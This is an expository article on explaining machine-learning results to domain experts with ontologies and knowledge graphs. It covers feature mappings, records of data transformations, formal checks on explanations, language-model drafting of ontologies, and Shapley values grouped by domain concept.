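# Using ontologies and knowledge graphs to explain machine-learning results to domain experts

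## What a domain expert is missing, and what an ontology can supply

Ontology-based explanation restates a machine-learning model's results in the concepts of the field where people use the model. Its readers are domain experts, such as doctors, engineers, biologists or social workers, who have long training in their own field and none in machine learning. An ontology is a formal statement of a field's concepts and the relations between them, for instance that a dry cough is a kind of cough.

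Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023), in *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, built a model that estimates the risk that a person newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes will develop chronic kidney disease within a year. For one patient, the estimate was 66.35%. The model's input is a row of numbers covering age group, sex and past diagnoses, with a column for each group of diagnosis codes. The table shows that format beside a clinical one. The column names, counts and contributions are made up for illustration.

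| What the model handles | What a doctor can read |
|---|---|
| output = 0.6635 | 66% risk of chronic kidney disease within a year |
| ccs_98 = 4, contribution +0.09 | Repeated diagnoses of essential hypertension, a disease of the circulatory system, raised the estimate |
| age_3 = 1, contribution +0.05 | The patient was 55 or older when the diabetes began, which raised the estimate |

The right-hand column is far better, but it still leaves a doctor with questions. When Chari and colleagues showed their dashboard to four clinicians, the questions included "how does a skull fracture elevate CKD [chronic kidney disease] risk?" and "how are hemorrhoids linked to the circulatory system?" The second question arose because the classification scheme did not match the way the clinician sorts diseases.

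Plain wording is not enough either. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, worked with experts in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, surgery and satellite monitoring. In all five fields, confusion about the features (a model's input columns) was a major obstacle to using the model. The child-welfare model was a simple linear regression that converted more than 400 features into a risk score from 1 to 20. People had chosen the features by hand and described them in English, but screeners were still confused by entries such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE", and by features with no obvious connection to abuse, such as whether the family received food aid.

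Experts differed in what they wanted instead. In online education, broad concepts such as "participation" served people better than separate measures of coursework. Security analysts wanted the raw network logs, because they had to look up the specific domains a suspect machine had contacted. An ontology suits the educators' problem, but it helps the analysts only if each concept links to the records behind it.

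### What models return

How much an expert has to decode depends on the kind of model. A classifier returns a class, such as "grant the loan" or "refuse it", usually with a score. The kidney model is a classifier, and 66.35% is its score for the class of patients who go on to develop the disease. A regression model returns a quantity, such as a house price in dollars. A clustering algorithm returns only a group number for each case. If it puts patients 12, 40 and 77 in cluster 3, the expert has to work out what they have in common.

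Developers usually rescale and encode data before training a model. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows the same explanation of one Californian house-price prediction in two formats. In the model's format, the median income is 1.23, the location is a pair of coordinates, and a column called ocean_prox_nearbay has the value 1.00. In the readable format, the median income is $34,231 and the houses are near the bay in San Bruno.

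### Ontologies and knowledge graphs

*On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) describes an ontology as a collection of axioms, which are statements in a logical language that restrict what the ontology's terms can mean. The core of an ontology is a hierarchy of concepts. The paper's example describes a small university in six lines of description logic, the family of languages behind the web standard OWL. The sign ⊑ means "is a kind of", ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "at least one".

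| Axiom or fact | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Researcher ⊑ Person ⊓ ∃has.PhD | Every researcher is a person with a PhD |
| Professor ⊑ Researcher ⊓ ∃has.TenuredPosition | Every professor is a researcher with a tenured position |
| Researcher(Bob) | Bob is a researcher |
| Professor(Mike) | Mike is a professor |
| CollaboratesWith(Bob, Mike) | Bob and Mike collaborate |
| SupervisedBy(Bob, Mike) | Mike supervises Bob |

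The top two lines are general axioms and the other four are facts about individuals. Mike's PhD is not listed, but a reasoner, a program that works out what the axioms imply, infers it in two steps. Mike is a professor and therefore a researcher, and every researcher has a PhD. In the same way, a reasoner can infer that a patient with essential hypertension has a disease of the circulatory system.

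OWL treats a missing fact as unknown, so if nothing states or implies whether Bob is a professor, the answer is unknown. But a model's table often has a 0 both for a patient without hypertension and for a patient whose hypertension nobody recorded.

A knowledge graph stores facts about particular things as nodes joined by labelled, directed links. *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs* (Schramm, Wehner and Schmid, 2024) gives the example of the node "Klara", the link "worksAt" and the node "BMW", which together form one triple. The whole graph is a set of such triples, formally a subset of V × E × V, where V is the set of nodes and E the set of links. The four facts about Bob and Mike would fit in a knowledge graph, but the two general axioms need an ontology. *Semantic Web Technologies for Explainable Machine Learning Models* (Seeliger, Pfaff and Krcmar, 2019) makes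 roughly the same distinction. In practice, knowledge graphs and ontologies overlap, since knowledge graphs usually take their concepts from an ontology.

### Terms for explaining a model

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why the model gave a particular block of houses its price. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over all cases, for example that income affects its predicted prices across California more than location does.

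Feature attribution, a common form of local explanation, gives each feature a share of one prediction. If the average predicted price is $200,000 and the prediction for this block is $215,000, an attribution might assign +$40,000 to the nearby bay and −$25,000 to low local incomes. The popular SHAP method estimates Shapley values, which set these shares by a rule from game theory.

Clinicians understand such explanations better than the complaints about features might suggest. Those studied in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* understood explanations given as attributions, rules or "what if" changes to the patient. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most of the cardiovascular staff agreed that SHAP was excellent for a quick overview and often sufficient. This evidence suggests that the bars in an attribution chart are not the main obstacle, and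 that an ontology can help more with the labels.

A surrogate model is a simple model, often a decision tree, that developers train to copy the outputs of the model they want to explain. A bank might train a small tree to predict which applications its neural network approves, rather than which borrowers repay. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the two models agree, so a tree that matches the network on 930 of 1,000 applications has a fidelity of 93%. A tree that perfectly copies an inaccurate network has a fidelity of 100% but is just as inaccurate as the network.

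### Three uses of an ontology

An ontology can name the model's inputs, describe the cases that receive a given output, or add domain facts that the model never used. These uses support different claims, even when they appear together on one screen.

Naming the inputs requires a mapping, which links a condition on the features to a concept. Papi's *Semantic Explanations and Reasoning for Machine Learning Models* gives the toy example that x is a student if a₁(x) + a₂(x) ≤ 3, where a₁ and a₂ are two features of case x. Under what Papi calls the sound reading, everyone who meets the condition is a student. The exact reading adds that every student meets the condition. In medicine, a kidney-disease code in a patient's record is decent evidence of the disease. But an exact mapping from the code would count undiagnosed patients as not having the disease, and Chari and colleagues report that most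 of the estimated 37 million Americans with kidney disease are undiagnosed.

A reasoner will also apply a bad definition without flagging the error. Confalonieri and Guizzardi show how to simplify a heart-attack prediction for lay readers, using a small ontology that defines high blood pressure as the combination of two findings, asymptomatic chest pain and an upsloping segment on the ECG. The lay version replaces both findings with "high blood pressure" and the 89% risk with "high". The ontology is only illustrative, and no cardiologist would accept the definition, but a patient who read the result would conclude that the model based its prediction on blood pressure.

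Describing the cases starts from the model's outputs. One collects cases the model puts in a class and cases it leaves out, then searches for a concept that covers the first group and excludes the second. The result might be "patients with a circulatory disease and at least one infection". This is called class expression learning, and *Ontolearn* (2025) presents a current open-source library for it. In an earlier application reported by Seeliger and colleagues, Sarker and co-workers linked the objects in photographs to an ontology, then searched for expressions that fitted the labels a neural network had given the photographs.

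Added facts are the easiest to mistake for an explanation. Chari and colleagues' dashboard showed passages from the American Diabetes Association's guidelines beside the predicted risk, including advice to set blood-pressure targets for each patient. All four clinicians saw value in connecting the risk to guideline recommendations and to the patient's other conditions. Clinicians also asked for the patient's eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. Such facts help a doctor decide what to do about a 66% risk, but they cannot explain why the model predicted 66%, because its only inputs were diagnoses, age group and sex.

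### Why an explanation needs evidence about the model

Schramm and colleagues recall an image classifier that recognised horses correctly because every horse picture carried a particular watermark. A second classifier could give the same answers on the same pictures by responding to the horse itself. "Contains a horse" would describe the selected pictures equally well in both cases, and the ontology would be the same, so reasoning over it could not tell the two classifiers apart. Running both again with the watermark covered would show which one relies on it.

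A named input therefore explains a prediction only if an attribution or an experiment on the model shows that the input affected the prediction. A description of cases must at least be checked against the model's outputs. Papi accepts a formula as an explanation of one case only if the formula covers that case and the classifier gives the same class to every case the formula covers. This rules out descriptions that also cover cases the classifier puts in other classes, but "contains a horse" would still pass if every horse picture in the collection had the watermark. Guideline facts that the model never received are not part of the explanation, even if they have been carefully checked.

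Developers can avoid part of the problem by building the ontology into the model during training, so that the model uses the ontology's concepts to make predictions. Nakagawa, Pires and colleagues (2021) note in *Semantic Description of Explainable Machine Learning Workflows for Improving Trust* that this may reduce accuracy and that the result often suits only one model and one field. Explanations added after training work with any model, but they may misrepresent how it makes predictions.

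Surveys differ on how much evidence they require that an explanation reflects how the model reached its decision. According to Schramm and colleagues, Tiddi and Schlobach's survey includes methods that justify a decision by outside reasoning, independently of how the model reached it. Schramm and colleagues leave such methods out of their own survey. Seeliger and colleagues raise a similar doubt about ExpLOD, which explains a recommendation by finding properties that the recommended item shares with items the user liked. "You liked two films by this director" can be true even if the recommender used other customers' ratings. That may be good enough for choosing a film, but an expert deciding whether to rely on a prediction needs an explanation that reflects how the model reached it.

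An ontology does seem to make existing evidence about a model more useful. *OCCAM* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote reports on how an image classifier decides, using statistics from interventions on the classifier. The language model received these statistics either in a flat data file or organised in an ontology. Human and AI judges rated how well a set of images supported each report on a scale from 1 to 5, and every group of judges gave the highest scores to the reports that drew on the ontology. The underlying evidence was the same in both conditions, which suggests that the gain came from how it was organised. However, judging reports against images is a looser test than measuring their fidelity to the classifier.

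### Origins

Work on both explanation and knowledge graphs dates back to the 1970s. According to Seeliger and colleagues, researchers studied explanation intensively for expert systems and tutoring systems from the 1970s to the early 1990s, then mostly left it alone until machine learning revived the interest. Schramm and colleagues trace knowledge graphs to the semantic networks of a university project that ran from 1972 to 1980. WordNet, a database of word meanings, came later, followed by the general-purpose graphs DBpedia and Freebase. Google's Knowledge Graph followed in 2012, and Confalonieri and Guizzardi credit it with helping to make ontologies popular again.

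In 2019 Seeliger and colleagues surveyed papers that combined ontologies or knowledge graphs with machine learning to explain its results. Most of the work concerned neural-network classifiers or embeddings (numerical representations of the items in a graph), and regression appeared only in systems that also handled other techniques. In *Knowledge graphs as tools for explainable machine learning* (2022), Tiddi and Schlobach still presented it as a hypothesis that background knowledge from graphs could make explanations more meaningful and trustworthy. For *Sobre a Interação entre Inteligência Artificial Explicável (XAI) e Ontologias*, Maddalena, Baião and colleagues searched the literature from 2018 to 2025, kept 28 of 440 records and added three papers they already knew. They found that ontologies are mostly used to define terms and supply context, especially in biomedicine, and that few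 studies systematically test whether users understand the explanations any better.

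## Describing the domain, the data and its transformations

To put a prediction into a doctor's terms, a developer needs to know what each column measures and what happened to the measurement before the model received it. Much of this usually sits in scripts, or in the memory of whoever prepared the data. Getting it into a usable form takes five steps:

1. List the questions that the experts will ask.
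2. Reuse or build an ontology with the concepts needed to answer them.
3. Tie each column to an attribute, which is a property of something in the domain, with its unit and range.
4. Record every transformation that turns attributes into features.
5. State the mappings from conditions on features to concepts in the ontology.

The running example is a made-up model that predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital.

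### From questions to an ontology

Ontology engineers call the questions an ontology has to answer "competency questions". For the hospital model, one might be "For which patients with a circulatory disease does the model predict a stay longer than a week?" To answer it, the ontology must include a hierarchy of diseases, a link from patients to their diagnoses and a predicted stay in days. It can leave out cardiac anatomy because the question doesn't require it.

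Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CQ4OE*, identified the axioms needed to answer each of 118 such questions. One question, from an ontology of African wildlife, is "Which plants eat animals?" Its wording supplies the terms Plant, Animal and eats. The answer also requires a concept that isn't in the question, CarnivorousPlant, and the axioms CarnivorousPlant ⊑ Plant and CarnivorousPlant ⊑ ∃eats.Animal. The team kept an axiom only if removing it would make the question unanswerable, which is a good rule for keeping an ontology small. The Software Ontology has 8,087 axioms, including imports, but a fragment of 80 was enough to answer 35 questions.

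Those numbers are a reason to reuse part of an existing ontology rather than write a new one, provided the existing one covers the field. In *SemML*, Zhou, Svetashova and colleagues (2021) built their own ontology for the welding of car bodies at Bosch because they found that none of the published manufacturing ontologies covered it well enough.

### Tying columns to attributes

For the hospital model, the result of the third and fourth steps could be a table like this one.

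| Column | Attribute and unit | Steps before training |
|---|---|---|
| sbp_z | Systolic blood pressure on admission, in mmHg | Fill blanks with 128; subtract the mean, 130; divide by the standard deviation, 12 |
| adm_emergency, adm_planned | Type of admission | Make one column of zeros and ones per type |
| log_stay (the output) | Length of stay, in days | Take the natural logarithm |

At Bosch, engineers linked raw columns with names such as QV, Wear and Tipdresscount to the terms Q-Value, WearCount and DressCount in the welding ontology. The ontology defines WearCount as a status of the electrode cap, the part that presses on the metal, and as a kind of tool wear. It also assigns every measure of tool wear to one group of features. A reasoner could therefore infer how the software should process the Wear column, so the engineer did not have to specify it.

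One attribute often becomes several features. In the Californian house-price model, for example, proximity to the ocean becomes one column for each category. *Pyreal*, the software by Zytek and colleagues, handles this by having the developer label each transformation as needed by the model, the reader, or both. Only the model needs a category split into columns, whereas latitude and longitude are converted to a neighbourhood just for the reader. After computing an explanation, the software undoes the steps that made the data harder to read and then applies the ones meant for the reader.

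Putting an attribute back together also means combining its contributions. If "near the bay" adds $30,000 to a prediction and "not inland" adds $10,000, the obvious total for proximity to the ocean is $40,000. With Shapley values, this total is certain to match what the attribute would have received as a single feature only if the model adds up the effects of its features. In other models the two can differ, partly because common versions of the method also run the model on impossible houses that are both inland and near the bay.

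### Working back from a coefficient

Suppose the hospital model is a linear regression, and the blood-pressure feature has a coefficient of 0.18:

log(stay) = 0.18 × z + other terms, where z = (pressure − 130) / 12

A doctor can do nothing with 0.18 as it stands. Working backwards gives a usable number:

1. A pressure 12 mmHg higher raises z by 1.
2. That raises the predicted logarithm by 0.18.
3. Undoing the logarithm turns the addition into a multiplication, by e^0.18 ≈ 1.20.

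If the rest of the record is the same, the model therefore predicts a stay about 20% longer for a patient whose pressure is 12 mmHg higher. A prediction of five days becomes six, and ten becomes twelve. A difference of 24 mmHg applies this increase twice, making the stay about 43% longer. This calculation doesn't use the mean of 130 mmHg, but the mean is needed to convert a patient's z value back to a pressure. For example, z = 1.5 means 148 mmHg.

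Small omissions from the record could make the answer wrong. If the developer had used logarithms to base 10, the same coefficient would mean a stay 51% longer. Developers also often take the logarithm of days plus one, because a same-day discharge is a stay of zero days and zero has no logarithm. The factor of 1.20 would then apply to days plus one, so a one-day prediction would rise by 39% and a ten-day prediction by 22%, and no single percentage would be right for every patient. The standard deviation of blood pressure must come from the training data, even if blood pressure varies more in the hospital that now uses the model.

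The explanation also needs careful wording. The 20% compares the model's predictions for two patients who differ in blood pressure, so it does not show that lowering a patient's pressure would send them home sooner. Undoing the logarithm gives a typical stay, which is usually shorter than the average because a few very long admissions pull the average up.

### Transformations with no clean inverse

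Scaling and logarithms are easy to undo. Other common steps lose information, or mix attributes together.

Principal component analysis replaces correlated features with a smaller number of weighted sums. Say the developer standardises blood pressure and body weight, combines them as c = 0.71 × z_pressure + 0.71 × z_weight, and drops the other component. A rise of one unit in c could come from a pressure 17 mmHg higher, a higher weight, or some of each. The ontology has no concept for c, and a label such as "cardiovascular load" would be made up. In a linear model, the developer can still recover the effect of each attribute. If c has a coefficient of 0.20, standardised pressure has an effective coefficient of 0.20 × 0.71 ≈ 0.14, so 12 mmHg more makes the predicted stay about 15% longer. With a non-linear model, the developer has to change the original pressure, run the whole pipeline again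 and compare the predictions.

Learned embeddings are even harder to describe. A neural network that predicts length of stay might turn an admission note into 200 numbers without units. Rotating all 200 together and adjusting the next layer to match would leave every prediction unchanged, so a name given to any one number describes an arbitrary result of one training run. It makes more sense to delete a sentence from the note, rerun the model and report the change in predicted length of stay.

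A filled-in value can also be mistaken for a measurement. If nobody measured a patient's blood pressure, the model in the table received 128 mmHg, and converting z back gives 128. In the sample code for *Pyreal*, the developer labels the filling-in step as one that applies to the readable version too, so a reader would not know that the number is a substitute unless the developer marks it. The doctor should see "not recorded; the model assumed 128 mmHg", and the ontology should not list the patient as having normal blood pressure.

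A feature can be readable even when its transformation has no inverse, as in the welding data. Zhou and colleagues reduced each curve of current, voltage or resistance to eight numbers, such as its maximum, mean and length. Many different curves share the same eight numbers, so the curve cannot be rebuilt from them, but an engineer still knows what a maximum current is. The team also created features that can be read without undoing any transformation, such as WearDiff, the change in the wear count since the previous weld, and NewCap, which is 1 just after someone replaces the electrode cap. The standardised blood pressure is the opposite case, since its transformation has an exact inverse but the value means nothing to a doctor until someone applies it.

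### Recording the pipeline

A record of the transformations is more useful if other software can read it. *ML-Schema* (Publio, Esteves and colleagues, 2018) presents a shared vocabulary for describing machine-learning experiments, developed by a World Wide Web Consortium community group. In this vocabulary, the patient table is a Dataset, the column sbp_z is a Feature, linear regression is an Algorithm, one execution of the training code is a Run, and the measured accuracy is a ModelEvaluation. Many of these things have different names in older vocabularies. A Run, for example, is an "algorithm execution" in Exposé and a "DM-Operation" in DMOP. The paper includes a table of equivalents for four of the older vocabularies, so that tools built on different vocabularies can exchange records.

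ML-Schema describes the learning process but not the domain. It can record that sbp_z is a feature, but a separate medical ontology is needed to record that the column measures blood pressure. Publio and colleagues suggest that ML-Schema records may make models easier to interpret, but they do not test this with users.

The Explainable ML Pipeline Ontology (XMLPO) covers data preparation in more detail. In *XMLPO*, Xhani, Rebelo Moreira and colleagues extended the earlier workflow ontology by Nakagawa and colleagues, which could not describe methods of cleaning, scaling or encoding data. They started from 17 competency questions, including "How many values are missing?" and "Which features have a positive or negative impact?" The ontology has four modules, which cover general concepts, data and preprocessing, the model, and the explanation. A developer enters the details of a project and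 then retrieves the answers to these questions with database queries.

The team tried XMLPO at a company in the car industry that wanted to predict attributes of a product line. They trained several models, used SHAP to find the most influential features, and recorded the steps and results in the ontology. The best-documented model explained 80% of the variation in the quantity it predicted. The team then showed the query results to stakeholders, who said that the ontology helped them understand the pipeline better and that the top features matched their intuition.

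That is weak evidence of a benefit to domain experts. The paper names data scientists as the ontology's intended users and reports that they understand the pipeline and the influential features better. It does not give the number of stakeholders or compare them with people who saw the same results without the ontology. The stakeholders agreed with the top features, but SHAP would have produced the same list without the ontology. A doctor might well want to know how many blood-pressure values were missing, but few will ask which code library trained the model.

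Someone who knew both ontologies and machine learning needed about two days to apply XMLPO to a case by hand. A record made this way can also go out of date as soon as someone edits the code. *ExeKGLib* (Klironomos, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this second problem by making the record executable. The software stores a pipeline as a knowledge graph in which each task links to its method, its input and output data, and the next task. It checks the graph against a set of rules, for example that a training task must have at least two inputs, the features and the labels, then translates the graph into Python and runs it. Because the code is generated from the graph, a change to how the pipeline scales blood pressure is recorded in the graph before it runs.

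Bosch tested an earlier version of this approach with 28 experts in machine learning, welding and sensors. According to Klironomos and colleagues, participants completed more tasks, and in less time, with the system than without it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated it 4.28 for transparency, which covered how well it helped people understand and discuss machine-learning methods, and 4.87 for reusability. These scores concern building and reusing pipelines, so they do not show whether a welding engineer could use the graph to understand why the model predicted a bad weld.

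### SemML and the cost of an ontology

Bosch's larger system, SemML, covers most of the steps in one piece of software. Bosch applies it to resistance spot welding, which joins two metal sheets by passing a current through them. A single bad spot can stop an assembly line, and manufacturers traditionally check weld quality by destroying finished car bodies. SemML's models instead estimate the diameter of a welding spot, or predict the quality of the next weld from the previous ones.

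The welding engineers built the domain ontology themselves by filling in templates. To add the electrode cap, for example, an engineer picks the template for a system component and selects from a list the machine part that the cap belongs to. Each new term automatically adds between 4 and 25 classes and properties. A typical ontology for spot welding had 1,542 axioms, 84 classes and 246 properties that hold data values. The engineers then linked the raw data columns to those properties, chose a ready-made pipeline, and let the software adapt it to the available features.

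Zhou and colleagues tested these first two tasks with 14 Bosch experts after a half-hour introduction. Some experts took part in more than one role, so the test produced 25 results for building an ontology and 19 for linking columns.

| Task | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts create a term from a template | 90% of terms fully correct | About 50 seconds |
| Data scientists add the quality indicators | 100% | 39 seconds |
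| Both groups link columns to terms | 100% for most participants | About 50 seconds |

People with more domain expertise were faster and more accurate, while previous experience with ontologies made no significant difference. This is encouraging for efforts to have doctors or engineers describe their own data. However, the researchers designed the tasks so that experts would rarely disagree about the answers, and real datasets are likely to include columns that even experts find ambiguous.

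The data prepared for the system had 235 single-value features and 20 time series. At 50 seconds each, one person could link all of them in about three and a half hours. Most of the effort came earlier, in building the core ontology on which the templates depend. The team describes this work as onerous, slow and mentally demanding, but doesn't say how many hours it took. The engineers could later reuse much of the work on welding curves to describe hot-staking, a related process for joining wires. Users estimated that the number of meetings needed to understand a new dataset fell from about 18 to 8.

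The ontology could be used without losing accuracy. On one welding machine, a linear regression with features such as WearDiff had an average error of 1.61%, against 2.04% for a neural network given the same kinds of features. On a second machine, the network was slightly better, at 1.94% against 2.10%. Assuming that the next weld would be as good as the last gave errors of 3.19% on the first machine and 7.74% on the second.

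SemML also has a component for inspecting and explaining models, the ML Interpreter, which is the part closest to a domain expert's needs. The team collected only informal feedback on it and left a user study for later. Bosch's tests therefore show that experts can describe their domain and data in an ontology with little training, but not whether the description helps them understand a prediction.

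### From features to concepts

Linking sbp_z to blood pressure lets a doctor read a value. Saying that a patient has a raised reading takes a mapping, which Papi writes as a pair, with the condition on the features first and the concept second. If the doctor counts 140 mmHg or more as raised, the mapping for the hospital model is:

⟨ z ≥ 0.83, RaisedReading(x) ⟩

The threshold of 0.83 is (140 − 130) / 12. If the developer retrains the model on patients with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 15, the threshold becomes 0.80, and the old mapping is wrong but produces no error message. It is safer to write mappings in terms of the original attribute and have the software convert them using the recorded transformations.

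With these mappings, a query over the ontology, such as "patients with a raised reading and a circulatory disease", can serve as an explanation. To pass Papi's test, it must cover the case being explained and no case from another class. A query covers its "certain answers", the cases that must satisfy it given the mappings and the axioms.

Papi, Cima and colleagues, in *Semantic Explanations of Classifiers through the Ontology-Based Data Management Paradigm*, illustrate this with a film recommender. It recommends a film if the average of the public's and the critics' ratings is at least 5 out of 10 and the cast is not famous. The mappings and axioms are:

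| Condition or concept | Concept it implies |
|---|---|
| Public rating = 10 | Publicly acclaimed |
| Critics' rating = 10 | Critically acclaimed |
| Low budget and no famous cast | B-movie |
| Publicly acclaimed | Cult movie |
| Critically acclaimed | Cult movie |

For a low-budget film with an unknown cast and a 10 from both groups, "publicly acclaimed B-movie" and "critically acclaimed B-movie" both explain the recommendation. "Cult B-movie" covers every film that either of them covers. It is still valid because a film that must be a cult movie has a 10 from at least one group, so its average is at least 5 whatever the other group thought, and a B-movie has no famous cast. Papi and colleagues call a valid query the best explanation if no other valid query covers all the same cases and more, so "cult B-movie" is the best explanation here.

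The example also has some weaknesses. The recommender never uses the budget, but the explanation "B-movie" implies that a low budget mattered, because the ontology has no concept for an unknown cast alone. The recommender would also recommend a film with the same budget and cast but a 9 from both groups, yet the ontology provides no explanation for it. The film is a B-movie, but so are films with terrible ratings, and someone would have to add a concept such as "well rated" to distinguish them.

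Checking whether a query passes the test can be expensive. Papi and colleagues proved that verifying an explanation is coNP-complete under these restrictions:

- Every attribute has a finite number of possible values, so blood pressure would have to be in whole numbers or bands.
- The classifier and the feature side of each mapping are formulas without "for all" or "there exists".
- The concept side of each mapping states only that a case belongs to a concept or has some relation to something.
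- The ontology is in DL-Lite_R, a deliberately simple description logic, and contains no facts about individuals.
- The explanation is a conjunctive query, which joins conditions with "and".

In practice, coNP-complete means that a wrong explanation is easy to refute with one counterexample, such as a cult B-movie that the recommender rejects. Confirming a correct explanation means ruling out every possible counterexample, and no known method is guaranteed to do that in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Thirty yes-or-no features already give about a billion combinations to rule out. Checking an explanation only against the patients in a database takes less computation, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation holds for the next patient.

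To find the best explanation, the algorithm must also collect every concept that applies to the case, including those that follow from the hierarchy, and check each combination separately. The film has four such concepts, so there are 16 combinations, counting the empty one. A patient with 20 concepts would have about a million.

A few years earlier, Croce, Cima and colleagues had proposed using this kind of data management to explain classifiers, in *Ontology-based explanation of classifiers*. The more recent work extends the idea to several classifiers at once. In an example by Papi, in *Integrating and Reasoning with Data-Induced Information*, separate classifiers predict whether a patient is diabetic, male or pregnant, while the ontology states that no pregnant patient is male. The classifiers can still label one record as both male and pregnant. The method sets aside as few such records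 as possible and reasons over the rest. A doctor could also treat the contradictions as a warning about the models.

Cima, Console and Papi, in *Foundations of Formal Reasoning over Knowledge Bases Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Knowledge*, and Papi, in a follow-up, explain that this reasoning is even harder in general but becomes NP-complete if the ontology's axioms mention only concepts and no relations. In preliminary experiments, the general version handled moderately sized datasets and the restricted version handled much larger ones. None of this work tests the explanations on domain experts.

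### Drafting with language models

Building the ontology is the laborious part, and language models might reduce that work. Li and colleagues tested nine models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families on competency questions from six published ontologies. In the easier task, the models listed the classes and properties that a question mentions. They found 71.5% of the expected terms, but 44% of the terms they proposed had no match in the reference. They found every term for only 23.5% of the questions.

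Writing a whole ontology went much worse. The numbers below are average F1 scores, which combine the share of proposed items that are correct with the share of expected items that the model found.

| Part of the ontology | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Classes | 59.7% |
| Properties | 31.8% |
| Axioms | 15.0% |
| Hierarchy, including inferred links | 16.7% |
| Which classes each property connects | 12.4% |

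The models produced all the axioms needed to answer a question in only 2.1% of cases. In a typical failure, from an ontology of water supply, they wrote that a sensor is an asset but left out that a water meter is a meter, a meter is a sensor, and a sensor is a device. This is a serious gap for explanation, because software needs the hierarchy to replace "essential hypertension" with "disease of the circulatory system". When several agents drafted and repaired the ontology with a reasoner and an error checker, the average share of required axioms produced rose only from 18.3% to 24.2%.

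The scores probably understate how useful a draft can be. Li and colleagues compared each draft with a single reference, so a sensible alternative design counts as an error, and a mistake in matching names lowers every later score. Mismatched names explain only part of the low scores, since the average F1 was still 35.3% when the team counted only axioms whose terms had matched. The reference ontologies are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The test did not include the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which might do better. For now, the results support using a model to suggest terms and having an expert decide on the hierarchy and relations.

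*CQ4OE* does not test mappings from data columns to concepts, and Klironomos and colleagues give no error rate for the language model that suggests pipeline steps in ExeKGLib. Some caution is warranted because columns usually map to properties, and the models were much worse at properties than at classes. A draft mapping is easy to test on real records. If a language model writes "sbp_z ≥ 140" for a raised reading, the condition looks plausible but selects no patients, because the column holds standardised values that rarely go above 3. A doctor who sees zero raised readings on a cardiology ward will spot the mistake at once.

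## Explaining a predicted number by domain concepts

When a regression model predicts a quantity, an expert can ask how much of it came from each part of the record. Suppose the hospital replaces its linear model with a non-linear one, and software converts the output back to hours. The model predicts a stay of 96 hours for a reference patient. It predicts 142 hours for a second patient, who has the same record plus heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and pneumonia. The doctor wants to know how many of the extra 46 hours each diagnosis accounts for.

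In this made-up model, heart failure adds 20 hours to the prediction, atrial fibrillation 4 and pneumonia 10. Having all three adds another 12 hours. A real model would not come with such a list, so a developer would have to work out the shares by running the model on different combinations of conditions.

### Shapley values

The obvious method is to start from the reference patient, add the conditions one at a time and note how much the prediction rises at each step. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) reports that banks use the same method, which they call "walk analysis", to explain why a forecast of credit losses changed between two runs. The rises always add up to the total, but each condition's share depends on the order of the conditions. Pneumonia adds 10 hours if it comes first and 22 if it comes last, because the other 12 hours come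 from the combination of conditions and are counted toward whichever condition completes it.

Shapley values remove this dependence by averaging over every order. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the features, and the proceeds are the 46 hours.

| Order of adding the conditions | Heart failure | Atrial fibrillation | Pneumonia |
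|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, fibrillation, pneumonia | 20 | 4 | 22 |
| Heart failure, pneumonia, fibrillation | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Fibrillation, heart failure, pneumonia | 20 | 4 | 22 |
| Fibrillation, pneumonia, heart failure | 32 | 4 | 10 |
| Pneumonia, heart failure, fibrillation | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Pneumonia, fibrillation, heart failure | 32 | 4 | 10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **24** | **8** | **14** |

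In symbols, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n features, and the sum runs over every subset S of N that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the rise in the prediction when only the features in S take the patient's values, so the second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For heart failure, the weights are 1/3 when it comes first, 1/6 after fibrillation alone, 1/6 after pneumonia alone and 1/3 when it comes last:

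20/3 + 20/6 + 20/6 + 32/3 = 24

The three values add up to 46, as they must. The formula also gives equal values to features that play equal roles, and zero to a feature that never changes v.

Three features need only eight predictions, one for each combination, but each additional feature doubles that number. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general. SHAP therefore usually estimates them from a sample of combinations or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

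### Two ways to group features under a concept

A list of Shapley values can be hard to use even when every feature name is clear. *SurgeryLSTM* (2025) presents a neural network that predicts length of stay after spine surgery. The network's 20 most influential features included separate entries for lumbar decompression, cervical decompression, lumbar laminectomy, spinal instrumentation and two groups of spinal fusions. A surgeon who wants to know how much the type of operation mattered has to combine these entries by eye. *xMICD* (2026) describes the same problem in a model of deaths in intensive care, where SHAP values for raw diagnosis codes were "highly fragmented". Grouping the codes into clinical categories, such as respiratory disorders and infections, gave a clearer overview.

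An ontology can supply the groups. Once each column is linked to a disease, a reasoner can list all the columns that fall under "heart disease", which in the example are heart failure and atrial fibrillation. The developer can then calculate a number for the concept in two ways, which give different results.

| Method | Heart disease | Pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the Shapley values of the features | 24 + 8 = 32 | 14 | 46 |
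| Treat heart disease as one player | 30 | 16 | 46 |

With heart disease as one player, there are only two orders. Heart disease adds 24 hours if it comes before pneumonia and 36 if it comes after, an average of 30 hours.

The two values for heart disease differ only in how they divide the 12 hours that require all three conditions. If the conditions are separate features, each gets 4 hours, so heart disease, which covers two of them, gets 8. If heart disease is a single player, it splits the 12 hours equally with the remaining condition and gets 6.

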